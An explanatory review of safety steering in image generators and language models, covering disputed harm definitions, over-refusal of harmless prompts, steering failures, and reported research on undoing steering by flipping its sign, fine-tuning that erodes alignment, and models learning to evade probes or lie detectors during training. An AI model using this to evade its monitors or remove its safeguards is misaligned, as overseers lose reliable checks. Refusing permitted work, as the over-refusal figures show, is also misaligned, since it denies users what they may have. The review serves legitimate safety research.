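An operator who steers a generator away from "violence" chooses the word, but other people have already determined much of its effect. Norms about harm shape the training data, the list of unsafe terms, the strength setting and the classifiers that score the result. The main classifier, for instance, reflects moral ratings by people in the United States.

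Neither Brack and colleagues nor Schramowski and colleagues asked people what they found harmful. The user study of Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) covered only picture quality and fit to the caption, so it couldn't show whether people agreed about harm.

### What "Japanese body" produces

Schramowski and colleagues used a deliberately ambiguous prompt to see how training data shapes an image generator's associations. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 a nationality followed by the word "body", made 100 pictures for each of 50 countries, and counted those in which the nudity detector NudeNet found exposed genitals. A web search for such a phrase might return national flags, or lightly dressed people in a comparison of average bodies. "U.S. American body" produced pictures of that kind, but "Japanese body" mostly produced nudity.

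| Share of pictures showing nudity | Japan | Average of 50 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures closest to the phrase | 90% | 22% |
| Generated without steering | over 75% | 35% |
| Generated with SLD, strong setting | 12.0% | 9.25% |

The first row shows that the generator learned the pattern from how the English-language internet depicts Japanese bodies. Its training collection contains more than two billion pictures with English captions, and Schramowski and colleagues trace the result to a well-documented tendency in Western countries to sexualise Asian women.

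Steering removed about three quarters of the nudity and brought Japan's rate from more than twice the average to 1.3 times. But the countries' rates before and after steering had a rank correlation of 0.52, so countries with more nudity before steering tended to have more afterwards too. A rank correlation describes only the countries' order, and the remaining gaps are probably much smaller in percentage points, since the average is now below 10%. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that SLD reduces the bias without eliminating it, and that someone still has to find such biases and correct the data.

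Filtering the training data helped more here than on the I2P benchmark, where it reduced sexual pictures only modestly. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 had removed sexual pictures from its training data, and its average rate for the country prompts was 12% without steering. Adding SLD halved that rate. Perhaps filtering works best against nudity that users didn't request, though version 2.0's different text encoder may also explain the result.

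An association between a group and a harm can also make steering unfair. Suppose a model's directions for a nationality and for sexual content are unit vectors with a dot product of 0.4. A harmless text that mentions the nationality with a strength of 1 then has a position of 0.4 along the sexual direction. Projection removes everything along that direction, which reduces the nationality's strength by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, to 0.84. A nationality with no overlap would keep its full strength. Steering would therefore alter harmless pictures of one group more than those of another, and a filter built on the same direction would block pictures of that group more often. Schramowski and colleagues counted only nudity, so their experiment doesn't show whether this happened.

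The model can also make the opposite mistake and miss a harm. If the people who wrote the training text rarely noticed that a stereotype was insulting, the model has little evidence to learn that from.

### How much do people disagree?

For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to judge 1,000 generated pictures together with their prompts. They recruited similar numbers from each of 30 groups, formed by combining two genders, three generations and five ethnic groups. Each person saw about 50 pictures and rated how harmful they found each one and how harmful they thought others would find it. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same project, gives the average scores on a scale from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe).

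| Raters | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |

These differences are real but small. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For women and men it was 0.55, and for the youngest and oldest generations it was 0.503, almost no difference. Individual raters disagreed much more than group averages did. Agreement among all raters was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Young Black raters, the most cohesive group, agreed with each other about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else.

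The pictures were atypical, though, because they came from a public challenge to find unsafe output, and the researchers favored those where raters trained in a safety policy had split evenly. People would presumably agree more about explicit pornography.

The harms that policy-trained raters and classifiers both missed are more worrying for anyone who relies on classifiers. The researchers compared ordinary raters with policy-trained ones and with two automatic classifiers, ShieldGemma and LlavaGuard, the second of which Brack, Schramowski and Kersting had helped to develop. The trained raters and both classifiers agreed that 307 of the 450 pictures chosen for possible hate or stereotyping were safe, but the ordinary raters often disagreed. One objected to a picture because it "depicts Argentinians as living a stereotypically poor life". The trained raters could be stricter about violence,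 and marked many pictures as violent that ordinary raters found harmless.

The comparison makes the ordinary raters look somewhat strict because it uses the higher of each person's two scores. Rastogi and colleagues also don't know the trained raters' backgrounds, so they can't tell whether the policy or the people caused the blind spot. In a previous study of text conversations, the experts were stricter, so a developer can't correct for expert judgement just by making every threshold stricter.

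A small language model could not replace the missing people either. When the researchers asked a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma to rate the pictures, its scores had almost no correlation with the human ones (0.02). Telling it to answer as someone from a given group, such as a young East Asian woman, raised the correlation to 0.23. But the improvement was about the same for every group, so the instruction may have made the ratings better in general without capturing any group's particular view.

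### What filters and guardrails remove

Similar problems arise with text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters that developers use on training data and three guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe while a system is in use. They ran all seven on English web sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin. The table shows the percentage of sentences flagged by each of the four systems with the clearest differences.

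| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 47.3 | 61.4 | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 21.5 | 38.1 |
| MD-Judge | 31.3 | 43.3 | 33.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1 | 56.5 | 43.6 | 68.3 |

The first system is a list of sexual words that developers used to filter C4, the web text used as clean data in the 4chan experiment. The other three are guardrails from different organisations with different definitions of harm, yet all three flag women more often than men and transgender people more often than cisgender people. The rates are high because they cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged.

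The audit doesn't fully separate prejudice in the systems from prejudice in the text. If web pages mention transgender people more often in pornography, many of the flags could be correct. In the most extreme result, the word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of them, compared with 26.2% for other regions. Nearly every sentence in that sample contains a sexual term, so the sample probably comes from pornographic pages, which would make it a written counterpart of "Japanese body". Removing such pages could even weaken the association, but the same rule also removes harmless text, which is what causes the damage.

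Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences to estimate how much of the flagged text was harmless. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept came from a review that praised a drag queen as one of a story's most compelling characters. These figures don't give an error rate for ordinary use, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Two students from one discipline also provide a narrow range of judgements about what is harmful.

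The students' reasons are more informative than their totals. The students could name the harm of keeping a sentence and the harm of removing it, and the researchers sorted their answers by type.

| Subject | Harm of keeping | Sentences | Harm of removing | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treating people as goods | 41 | Making sex workers invisible | 22 |
| Race | Racial objectification | 32 | Losing mentions of a group | 37 |
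| Politics | Slanted framing | 17 | Losing a viewpoint | 54 |
| Risk | Invitations to risky behaviour | 35 | Losing practical information | 76 |
| Hate | Hate speech and discrimination | 14 | Losing first-person testimony | 16 |

The students marked an advertisement for a webcam site for removal because it objectified sex workers, but wanted to keep a Hyderabad escort agency's advertisement because removing it could leave sex workers unrepresented. The filters passed both advertisements and the guardrails flagged both, and it is hard to imagine a rule that would separate them. All three guardrails also flagged a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of letting in foreigners to gain voters. Keeping it could teach a model hostility toward immigrants, but removing all such sentences would leave the model unable to represent an opinion that many people hold. A medical sentence about examining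 a wart, which one filter and one guardrail flagged, was easier to judge because removing it would only have deprived people of health information.

Company policy also affects what a model classifies as harmful. Llama Guard's categories come from Meta's usage policy, and more than two thirds of the problems it reported in sentences that no filter had flagged concerned intellectual property or privacy. Three quarters of the problems MD-Judge reported in the same sentences concerned toxicity and the way the text represented people.

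### Steering away from "ugly"

People also steer pictures away from things that harm nobody. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found "ugly" to be common in negative prompts. Freepik, which makes the open image generator F-Lite, recommends a negative prompt that includes "disfigured face" and "missing limbs". Another prompt quoted in the paper adds "ugly" and "bad proportions".

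Most users presumably add such words to avoid malformed hands and extra legs. But negative prompting pushes the whole picture away from everything the generator has learned to associate with those words. "Missing limbs" may therefore work against someone who wants a portrait of an amputee, and "ugly" may remove wrinkles, large noses or anything else that web captions call ugly. SLD's list carries a similar risk, since "blood" and "bodily fluids" also belong in a picture of childbirth.

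The generators already favour a narrow range of looks. Dinkar and colleagues made 5,984 pictures of people with F-Lite and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and 60 social media users in the United Kingdom rated 1,200 of them. The raters judged the person's skin tone to be among the three lightest of six in 86.5% of cases, and their age to be between 18 and 34 in 74%.

None of these pictures involved a negative prompt, so the study doesn't measure how much "ugly" adds to the bias. Its test of whether generators fail to produce unflattering features was also inconclusive. A request for a woman with narrow lips produced women with fuller ones, but overall, pictures of women with features labelled negative matched their prompts best. The only evidence that steering enforces a beauty standard is therefore how negative prompting works and a developer's recommendation of these words. That is enough to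 justify a proper test, which would be easy to run.

### Blocking harmless requests

Overly broad safeguards also block requests that nearly everyone would accept. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the game Minecraft, and a harmful counterpart for each. The table shows how five systems of the time responded.

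| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused or answered safely |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with a safety checker | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through its programming interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

The refusal rates would be much lower for everyday prompts, because the researchers kept only harmless prompts that another model tended to refuse, but the differences between systems are still informative. The public version of DALL·E 3 refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts as the version for programmers. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applied a stricter policy for the general public. If so, the operator's choice made more difference than anything the generator had learned. DALL·E 3's programming interface did better than Imagen 3 and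 Flux on both safety and usefulness, so the trade-off the researchers describe between the two doesn't explain all the needless refusals, and some were poor judgement. For example, a harmless prompt for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes was refused, while the harmful version, which showed people planning such routes in a warehouse, was accepted.

This blocking came from filters on prompts and pictures. Steering avoids outright refusals, but it can still give users something other than what they asked for, which refusal rates don't measure. Automatic prompt rewriting, another way to avoid refusals, showed this problem in a test on harmless prompts that mention illegal activities. Rewriting reduced refusals by DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.

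### Who may change the definition?

Much of this disagreement supports Brack and colleagues' argument that operators should be able to edit the definition of harm without retraining the model. A medical school can delete "nudity" from the list of harmful concepts and a children's service can add to the list, while a developer who filters the training data makes one choice for all users.

Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, extend this flexibility to individual users. They add a small component to the generator that adjusts pictures to a user's profile. They train it on pairs of pictures, each with a risky picture and a safe version of the same scene. For a risky prompt, the safe version counts as the better response if the profile bans the concept, and the risky version does if the profile allows it. A profile takes up 16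 kilobytes and slows generation by about 6%. They report stronger suppression for restrictive profiles and better picture quality for permissive ones.

However, the 1,000 users are imaginary, and a language model inferred their limits from attributes such as age, gender, religion and mental health. The ratings that Rastogi and colleagues collected suggest that such guesses would often be wrong for real people, because members of the same group disagree so much. Asking users what they don't want to see would be simpler and more respectful.

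Personal settings also address only harm to the viewer. A man who asks for "Japanese body" may be content with the result, but none of his settings protects the women whom such pictures demean. Some limits therefore have to apply to every user, and someone has to choose them. Lei and colleagues apply such limits to illegal content, infringements of intellectual property and political content. The first two are fairly conventional, but the third would allow a system built to respect individual differences to suppress political pictures for everyone.

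Schramowski and colleagues warn that others could use techniques like theirs to censor generative models. Adding the name of a protest movement to the list of suppressed concepts takes no more effort than adding "nudity". Steering is well suited to censorship because it is hard to notice. A steered picture may look like an ordinary response to the prompt, whereas users who get a refusal know that they have hit a limit. Schramowski and colleagues therefore urge everyone who uses SLD to state openly what it suppresses.

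Publishing the list would reveal that a protest movement was on it, but not a bias like the one against Japanese women, because the word "nudity" doesn't show whose harmless pictures the steering will change. For filters, Stranisci and colleagues recommend publishing the word lists along with how often they flag text about different groups. Operators could do the same for steering by testing one neutral prompt across many groups and reporting what changed. The experiment with 50 countries needed only 5,000 pictures for each setting.

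## When does the steering fail, and how can it be undone?

Steering can fail even when everyone agrees on what counts as harm. The direction may not suit a particular input, or steering may suppress the harm but damage something else. The harmful concept also usually stays in the model, so other people may be able to restore it.

### Directions that don't suit every input

A steering vector (a list of numbers added to a model's activations) can work well on average and still fail on many inputs, as Daniel Tan and colleagues pointed out in 2024. Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in Tan and colleagues' tests, some behaviours hardly responded to steering and vectors transferred poorly to differently worded prompts.

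In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated why steering fails in Llama-2-7B-chat. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour or trait, where one answer shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. For each set, they averaged the difference between the model's activations for the two answers over 250 questions. They then added this average to the model's activations while it answered 500 new questions, and measured whether its preference moved toward the intended answer. For about a third of the questions, the preference moved in the opposite direction. The share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour.

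Rewording the training prompts didn't help. Seven formats produced vectors that often pointed in very different directions (cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86) but worked about equally well. More data would probably not have helped either, because repeated samples of 200 or more examples already gave almost identical vectors.

Steering with an average can fail because the average may not describe individual prompts. Suppose that for three prompts, the difference in the model's representations between showing a behaviour and not showing it is (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 0). The average is about (0.33, 0.67). Adding it pushes the first two prompts toward the behaviour but the third away from it, because the dot product of (−1, 0) and the average is negative. More examples of the same kinds would only make the estimate of this average more precise.

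Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and also when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped little along the vector. A developer can check both before using a vector. Braun and colleagues tested one model from 2023 on multiple-choice questions, and they doubt that these findings extend to methods that do more than add a fixed vector, such as Singh and colleagues' second method.

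*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failures by the geometry of each prompt's activations. In the most common type, which accounts for 30 to 90% of failures, the activation lies on the negative side of the steering direction. The paper concludes that the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt. But, as the example of the three prompts illustrates, the model might instead encode the concept along a different line. Another 10 to 27% of failures occur where the model is highly sensitive to small disturbances, and steering at a different layer may work better for these.

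Toxicity may be one of the harder concepts to steer. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) searched for groups of directions that all control the same concept. It found as many as five directions at right angles to one another in some models for simple factual statements, such as which country a city is in. Removing any of them made the model give wrong answers. It found no valid direction for toxicity. When the researchers removed the difference between the average activations for toxic and harmless text, the model stopped refusing outright but still wrote nothing toxic. Removing a direction computed in another way made the output unintelligible.

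In this narrow test, Yu and colleagues checked whether removing a direction would make the model produce toxic text. An operator wants to know whether steering makes such text rarer, and DeStein did make it much rarer. The failure in Yu and colleagues' test is therefore weak evidence against steering, though it fits Abdullaev and colleagues' finding that several shifts work somewhat better than one. Image generators have a similar problem, since a minority of prompts still produce flagged pictures under steering.

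### Damage to other abilities

An operator can try to make up for a poor direction by steering harder, but this does more damage. In Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan posts, strong steering raised the loss of the model trained on 10% toxic text from 2.62 to 3.23, nearly doubling its perplexity.

Loss and perplexity don't capture all the damage from steering. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B away from toxicity and also measured how close each continuation stayed to the subject of its prompt.

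| Steering strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
| 1 | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 4.77 | 0.303 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 6.86 | 0.263 |

The strongest setting removed 89% of the toxicity, but it doubled the perplexity and the text drifted off topic. A model can avoid an insult by changing the subject, which would look like a complete success if toxicity were the only measure. Simai and colleagues compared only results from the same run, because moving the unsteered model to a different type of graphics processor changed 232 of its 1,000 continuations.

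Steering can also affect behaviours that seem unrelated to the target. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the others in three open models. Side effects were common and often lopsided, so that steering toward one behaviour could strengthen a second while steering toward the second weakened the first. Entanglement alone can't explain this, because the overlap between two directions is the same whichever one the operator uses, so the two behaviours should either strengthen each other or weaken each other. The later layers, which process the altered activations, presumably add effects of their own. The paper also offers a partial remedy, a method that predicts before any steering which behaviours it will strengthen or weaken.

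A written instruction may be a better choice than steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) scores steering methods on their intended effect and on their side effects, which cover language quality, abilities, safety and reliability. On both models tested, any activation steering method that had a stronger effect than an instruction in the prompt also caused more side effects overall. This result depends partly on how the test combines side effects into one score, but it is still a strong practical argument against activation steering for models that follow instructions well. It provides little evidence about base models, which follow instructions poorly, or about image generators, which often fail to apply the "no" in "no violence".

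### Harmless goals that weaken safety

Steering for a harmless purpose can make a model less safe. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, steered three chat models from 2023 and 2024 with two kinds of vector that a developer might find useful. The first was meant to reduce needless refusals. They computed it from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the beginning of a refusal and the beginning of a helpful reply. The second was meant to make the model answer in JSON, a structured data format, and they computed it by comparing requests with and without an instruction to use JSON. Both worked as intended. In Gemma-7B, the first cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the second raised the share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%.

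Xiong and colleagues then gave the models 400 harmful requests. The compliance vector raised the share that Llama-3-8B answered from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B's share from 0% to 11.5%.

The first result occurs because the compliance vector is a refusal direction with its sign reversed, so it makes every refusal less likely, including the justified ones. The JSON result is more worrying, since neither the goal nor the examples involved refusal. Xiong and colleagues found that both vectors changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens, where a chat model usually begins either an apology or an answer. A reply that opens with a curly bracket has already passed the point where a refusal would normally begin, and the model tends to continue what it has started.

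The effect was smaller in a newer model, GPT-OSS-20B. The compliance vector raised its number of harmful answers from zero to three (6%) in a test of only 50 requests.

As a remedy, the researchers built a mixed vector from 50 harmless prompts paired with helpful replies and 50 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Llama-3-8B answered 4% of harmful requests without steering, 36% with the compliance vector and 5% with the mixed vector. Attempts to evade its refusals succeeded 73% of the time without steering, 93% with the compliance vector and 76% with the mixed vector.

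The mixed vector therefore undid nearly all the damage, but it may have done so by having little effect. Llama-3-8B refused 2% of harmless requests without steering and 1% with the mixed vector, a difference of one request in 100. Testing the vector on Gemma-7B, which had far more needless refusals to remove, would show whether it still reduces them. Until someone does this, it is safer to follow the researchers' other recommendation, which is to test a steered model's safety before release and again whenever developers change the vector, its strength or the layers it acts on.

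### What steering leaves behind

Steering can change what a model writes without removing the information behind it. In the earlier two-coordinate example, subtracting the toxic direction (0.6, 0.8) moved the state from (2.0, 1.0) to (1.4, 0.2). Anyone who knows the vector can add it back and recover the original state exactly, although the subtraction may hide the information from a particular probe.

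Projection along the same direction cannot be undone. It moves both (2.0, 1.0) and (1.4, 0.2) to (0.8, −0.6), so nobody can tell from the result which state the model started with. But projection removes only what lies along one line. As Simai and colleagues point out, a more flexible probe can often recover the concept from other patterns in the model's state.

The paper's own method also tries to remove those patterns. One small network compresses each state into 512 numbers, learning to leave out as much information about toxicity as possible. A second network rebuilds a full state from those numbers and a label, "toxic" or "non-toxic". To steer, the operator always supplies the label "non-toxic". The compression discards information, so the original state can't be recovered from the rebuilt one.

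To compare methods, Simai and colleagues trained new probes to tell whether the original prompt had been toxic. They trained them on the steered states and, where the steering was invertible, again after undoing it. The table gives the probes' accuracy (chance is 50%).

| Change to the states | As steered | After undoing the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | – |
| Matching the averages | 99.2% | 99.2% |
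| Adding a fixed direction | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Matching averages and spread | 71.3% | 84.9% |
| Compressing and rebuilding | 77.1% | 77.1% (no inverse) |

The two simple shifts made toxicity easier for the new probes to detect instead of hiding it. Moving every state by the same amount couldn't do that, because the states' relative positions wouldn't change. The shifts must have moved toxic and non-toxic states differently in this test, which in effect labelled them.

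Singh and colleagues' second method, which also matches the spread, lowered the probe's accuracy to 71.3%. A method can't go much lower without destroying content, because a prompt's subject alone predicts its toxicity 71.4% of the time. But when the researchers reversed the change, accuracy returned almost to its original level. Compression left more information for a probe to read at first, but nobody can recover the information it removed.

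Compression made the generated text unusable. Perplexity rose from 3.44 to 2,807 when the model generated text from the rebuilt states. Compressing and rebuilding the states with their original labels did similar damage, so the damage came from the lost information rather than the steering. A larger version with 2,048 numbers lowered perplexity to 10.9 and reduced toxicity from 0.163 to 0.050.

The variant that produced the much better text in the earlier table is not the one that removes information most permanently. It keeps the model's original state, which still contains its information about toxicity, and adds only the difference between the two rebuilt versions, one for each label. The probe test didn't cover this variant.

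Someone who sees only the finished text can't see these leftovers, but the model's later layers may have access to them. Simai and colleagues steered just before the output because later layers partly undo an earlier change by using tokens that the steering didn't change. A developer can still train a probe on the leftovers to monitor a model that operators are steering.

### Switching off, retraining and reversing

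Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can run it without the steering. Li and colleagues' 10% model was more toxic than the clean one when neither was steered, so adding toxic text to make steering more effective also makes the model worse if somebody turns the steering off. This mainly concerns open models, because users of a hosted service normally can't turn off steering that the company runs. Filtering the training data is harder to undo, at least for factual knowledge.

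Further training can also bring out harmful behaviour that a developer has suppressed. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) took a small version of Gemma 3 that handles pictures and text, and trained it further on 1,500 examples in which questions about people's faces received racist answers. Then they asked it unrelated questions about ordinary pictures. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and they kept the worst of three answers to each question.

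The average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7, and it still reached 39.1 when only 10% of the training examples were harmful. The paper gives the same figure and margin of error for a different experiment, in which all the examples were harmful but the training could change less of the model, so one of the two may be a copying error. The broader result doesn't depend on that figure, and it resembles what Wang and colleagues found with the toxic persona, where narrow training also led to bad behaviour on other subjects.

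Gulati and Raval tried to repair the model by steering it away from the misaligned direction and, separately, by training it on harmless examples. Both methods reduced the misalignment substantially, and the training could reduce it further than steering did, but neither removed it completely. Steering may therefore reduce the effect of bad training, but it is a poor substitute for going back to an earlier copy of the model.

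Reversing the steering takes even less effort than retraining, since it only requires changing a minus sign to a plus, as Poppi and colleagues did with their safety direction. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that their method can also steer toward harm, because the network that rebuilds a state accepts either label. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that vectors derived from one narrow kind of bad behaviour made a safe model answer harmful requests on many unrelated subjects. At high strengths the effect declined because the text became incoherent.

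Better steering makes this problem worse, because a direction that changes toxicity and little else is the most useful one both for suppressing toxicity and for producing fluent abuse. But people who can alter a model's activations can usually retrain it too, so the added danger is limited. A company that runs its own model can keep both the weights and the direction private. For an open model, publishing a precise direction for a harmful concept saves other people the work of finding it.

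### Training a model against a probe

A developer could avoid some of these weaknesses by using the model's concept of harm during training, so that the finished model needs no steering. For example, the developer could penalise the model whenever a probe detects harm in its activations. But the model might learn to avoid triggering the probe while still behaving harmfully.

Suppose a model stores toxicity in two numbers, a and b, and its output is as toxic as a + b. A probe has learned to read only a. At first a = 2 and b = 0, so the probe's reading and the output's toxicity are both 2. Training the model to lower the reading can reduce a to 0 and leave b unchanged, which removes the toxicity. It can also reduce a to 0 while raising b to 2, which lowers the reading just as much but leaves the output as toxic as before. If training also rewards imitating toxic text, the second solution scores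 better overall. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against such tools "The Most Forbidden Technique".

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tested this danger on a version of Gemma 3 with a billion parameters and no safety training. In one experiment, they trained it on 10,000 toxic comments and added a probe's toxicity score to the training loss. A developer might do this so that a model can learn facts from unfiltered social media without picking up its toxicity. Ordinary training on the comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%. With the probe penalty, the share was 35%, a difference of only three replies on 100 test prompts. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, while newly trained ones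 still detected toxicity well, so the model had apparently learned to evade the original probes a little.

Their other experiment went better. The original model wrote five replies to each prompt, and a probe picked the least and the most toxic. Wehner and Fritz then used direct preference optimisation to train the model to favour the less toxic one. For comparison, they also let an ordinary text classifier choose the replies. The last two columns of the table give the AUC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) of probes not used in the training.

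| Who chose the replies | Toxic replies | Existing probes | Newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (original model) | 23% | – | – |
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes reduced toxicity by more than a third, and toxicity remained easy to detect in the model's representations afterwards. The text classifier reduced toxicity more than the probes did, which Wehner and Fritz had expected because toxicity is visible in the text. They chose toxicity only as a convenient test case. They trained each version once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

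They suggest that preference training rewards the model for keeping the features that the probes rely on. A simpler explanation is that the probes scored only the original model's replies, before training began. Changes to the trained model's activations could not improve those scores, so training did not reward evading the probes. In the first experiment, the probe read the activations of the model in training at every step, and training could adjust them directly.

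Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built this separation into their method, which trains Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false statements. It works as follows:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
2. For a suspicious claim, the method asks the model in a separate text whether to keep, retract or correct it.
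3. A further probe scores the retraction or correction. During training, this probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the text.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for repairs that score well, provided that they are also legible and on topic.

The model in training can influence the score only through the words it writes, so it can't mislead the probe by changing its internal representations alone. It could still find wording that misleads the probe, as it could with any automatic judge.

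The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model, and its results on standard tests held steady. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model itself making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, because this made later claims more accurate too, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Using the same probes and corrections with the untrained model reduced false claims by roughly 31%. So the probes worked as a reward, but much of the benefit depends on keeping them running after training. Per rewarded correction, the probes cost about a ninetieth as much as the language model with web search that supplied their training labels.

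Other results are mixed, as Wehner and Fritz report in their survey of related work. In 2024, Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman found that penalising a probe's reading could reduce sycophancy. In 2025, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave found that training with a lie detector could make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector, depending on the set-up. The same year, Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner found that models learned to evade simple linear probes during reinforcement learning, but probes that weigh or select among many tokens were harder to evade.

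Wehner and Fritz recommend training new probes afterwards, which restored high accuracy in their tests and took fewer resources than maintaining a large collection from the start. However, new probes need correctly labelled examples. A classifier can label the model's replies for toxicity, but a deceptive reply may give no sign that anything is wrong, so a developer would have little to check the new probe against.
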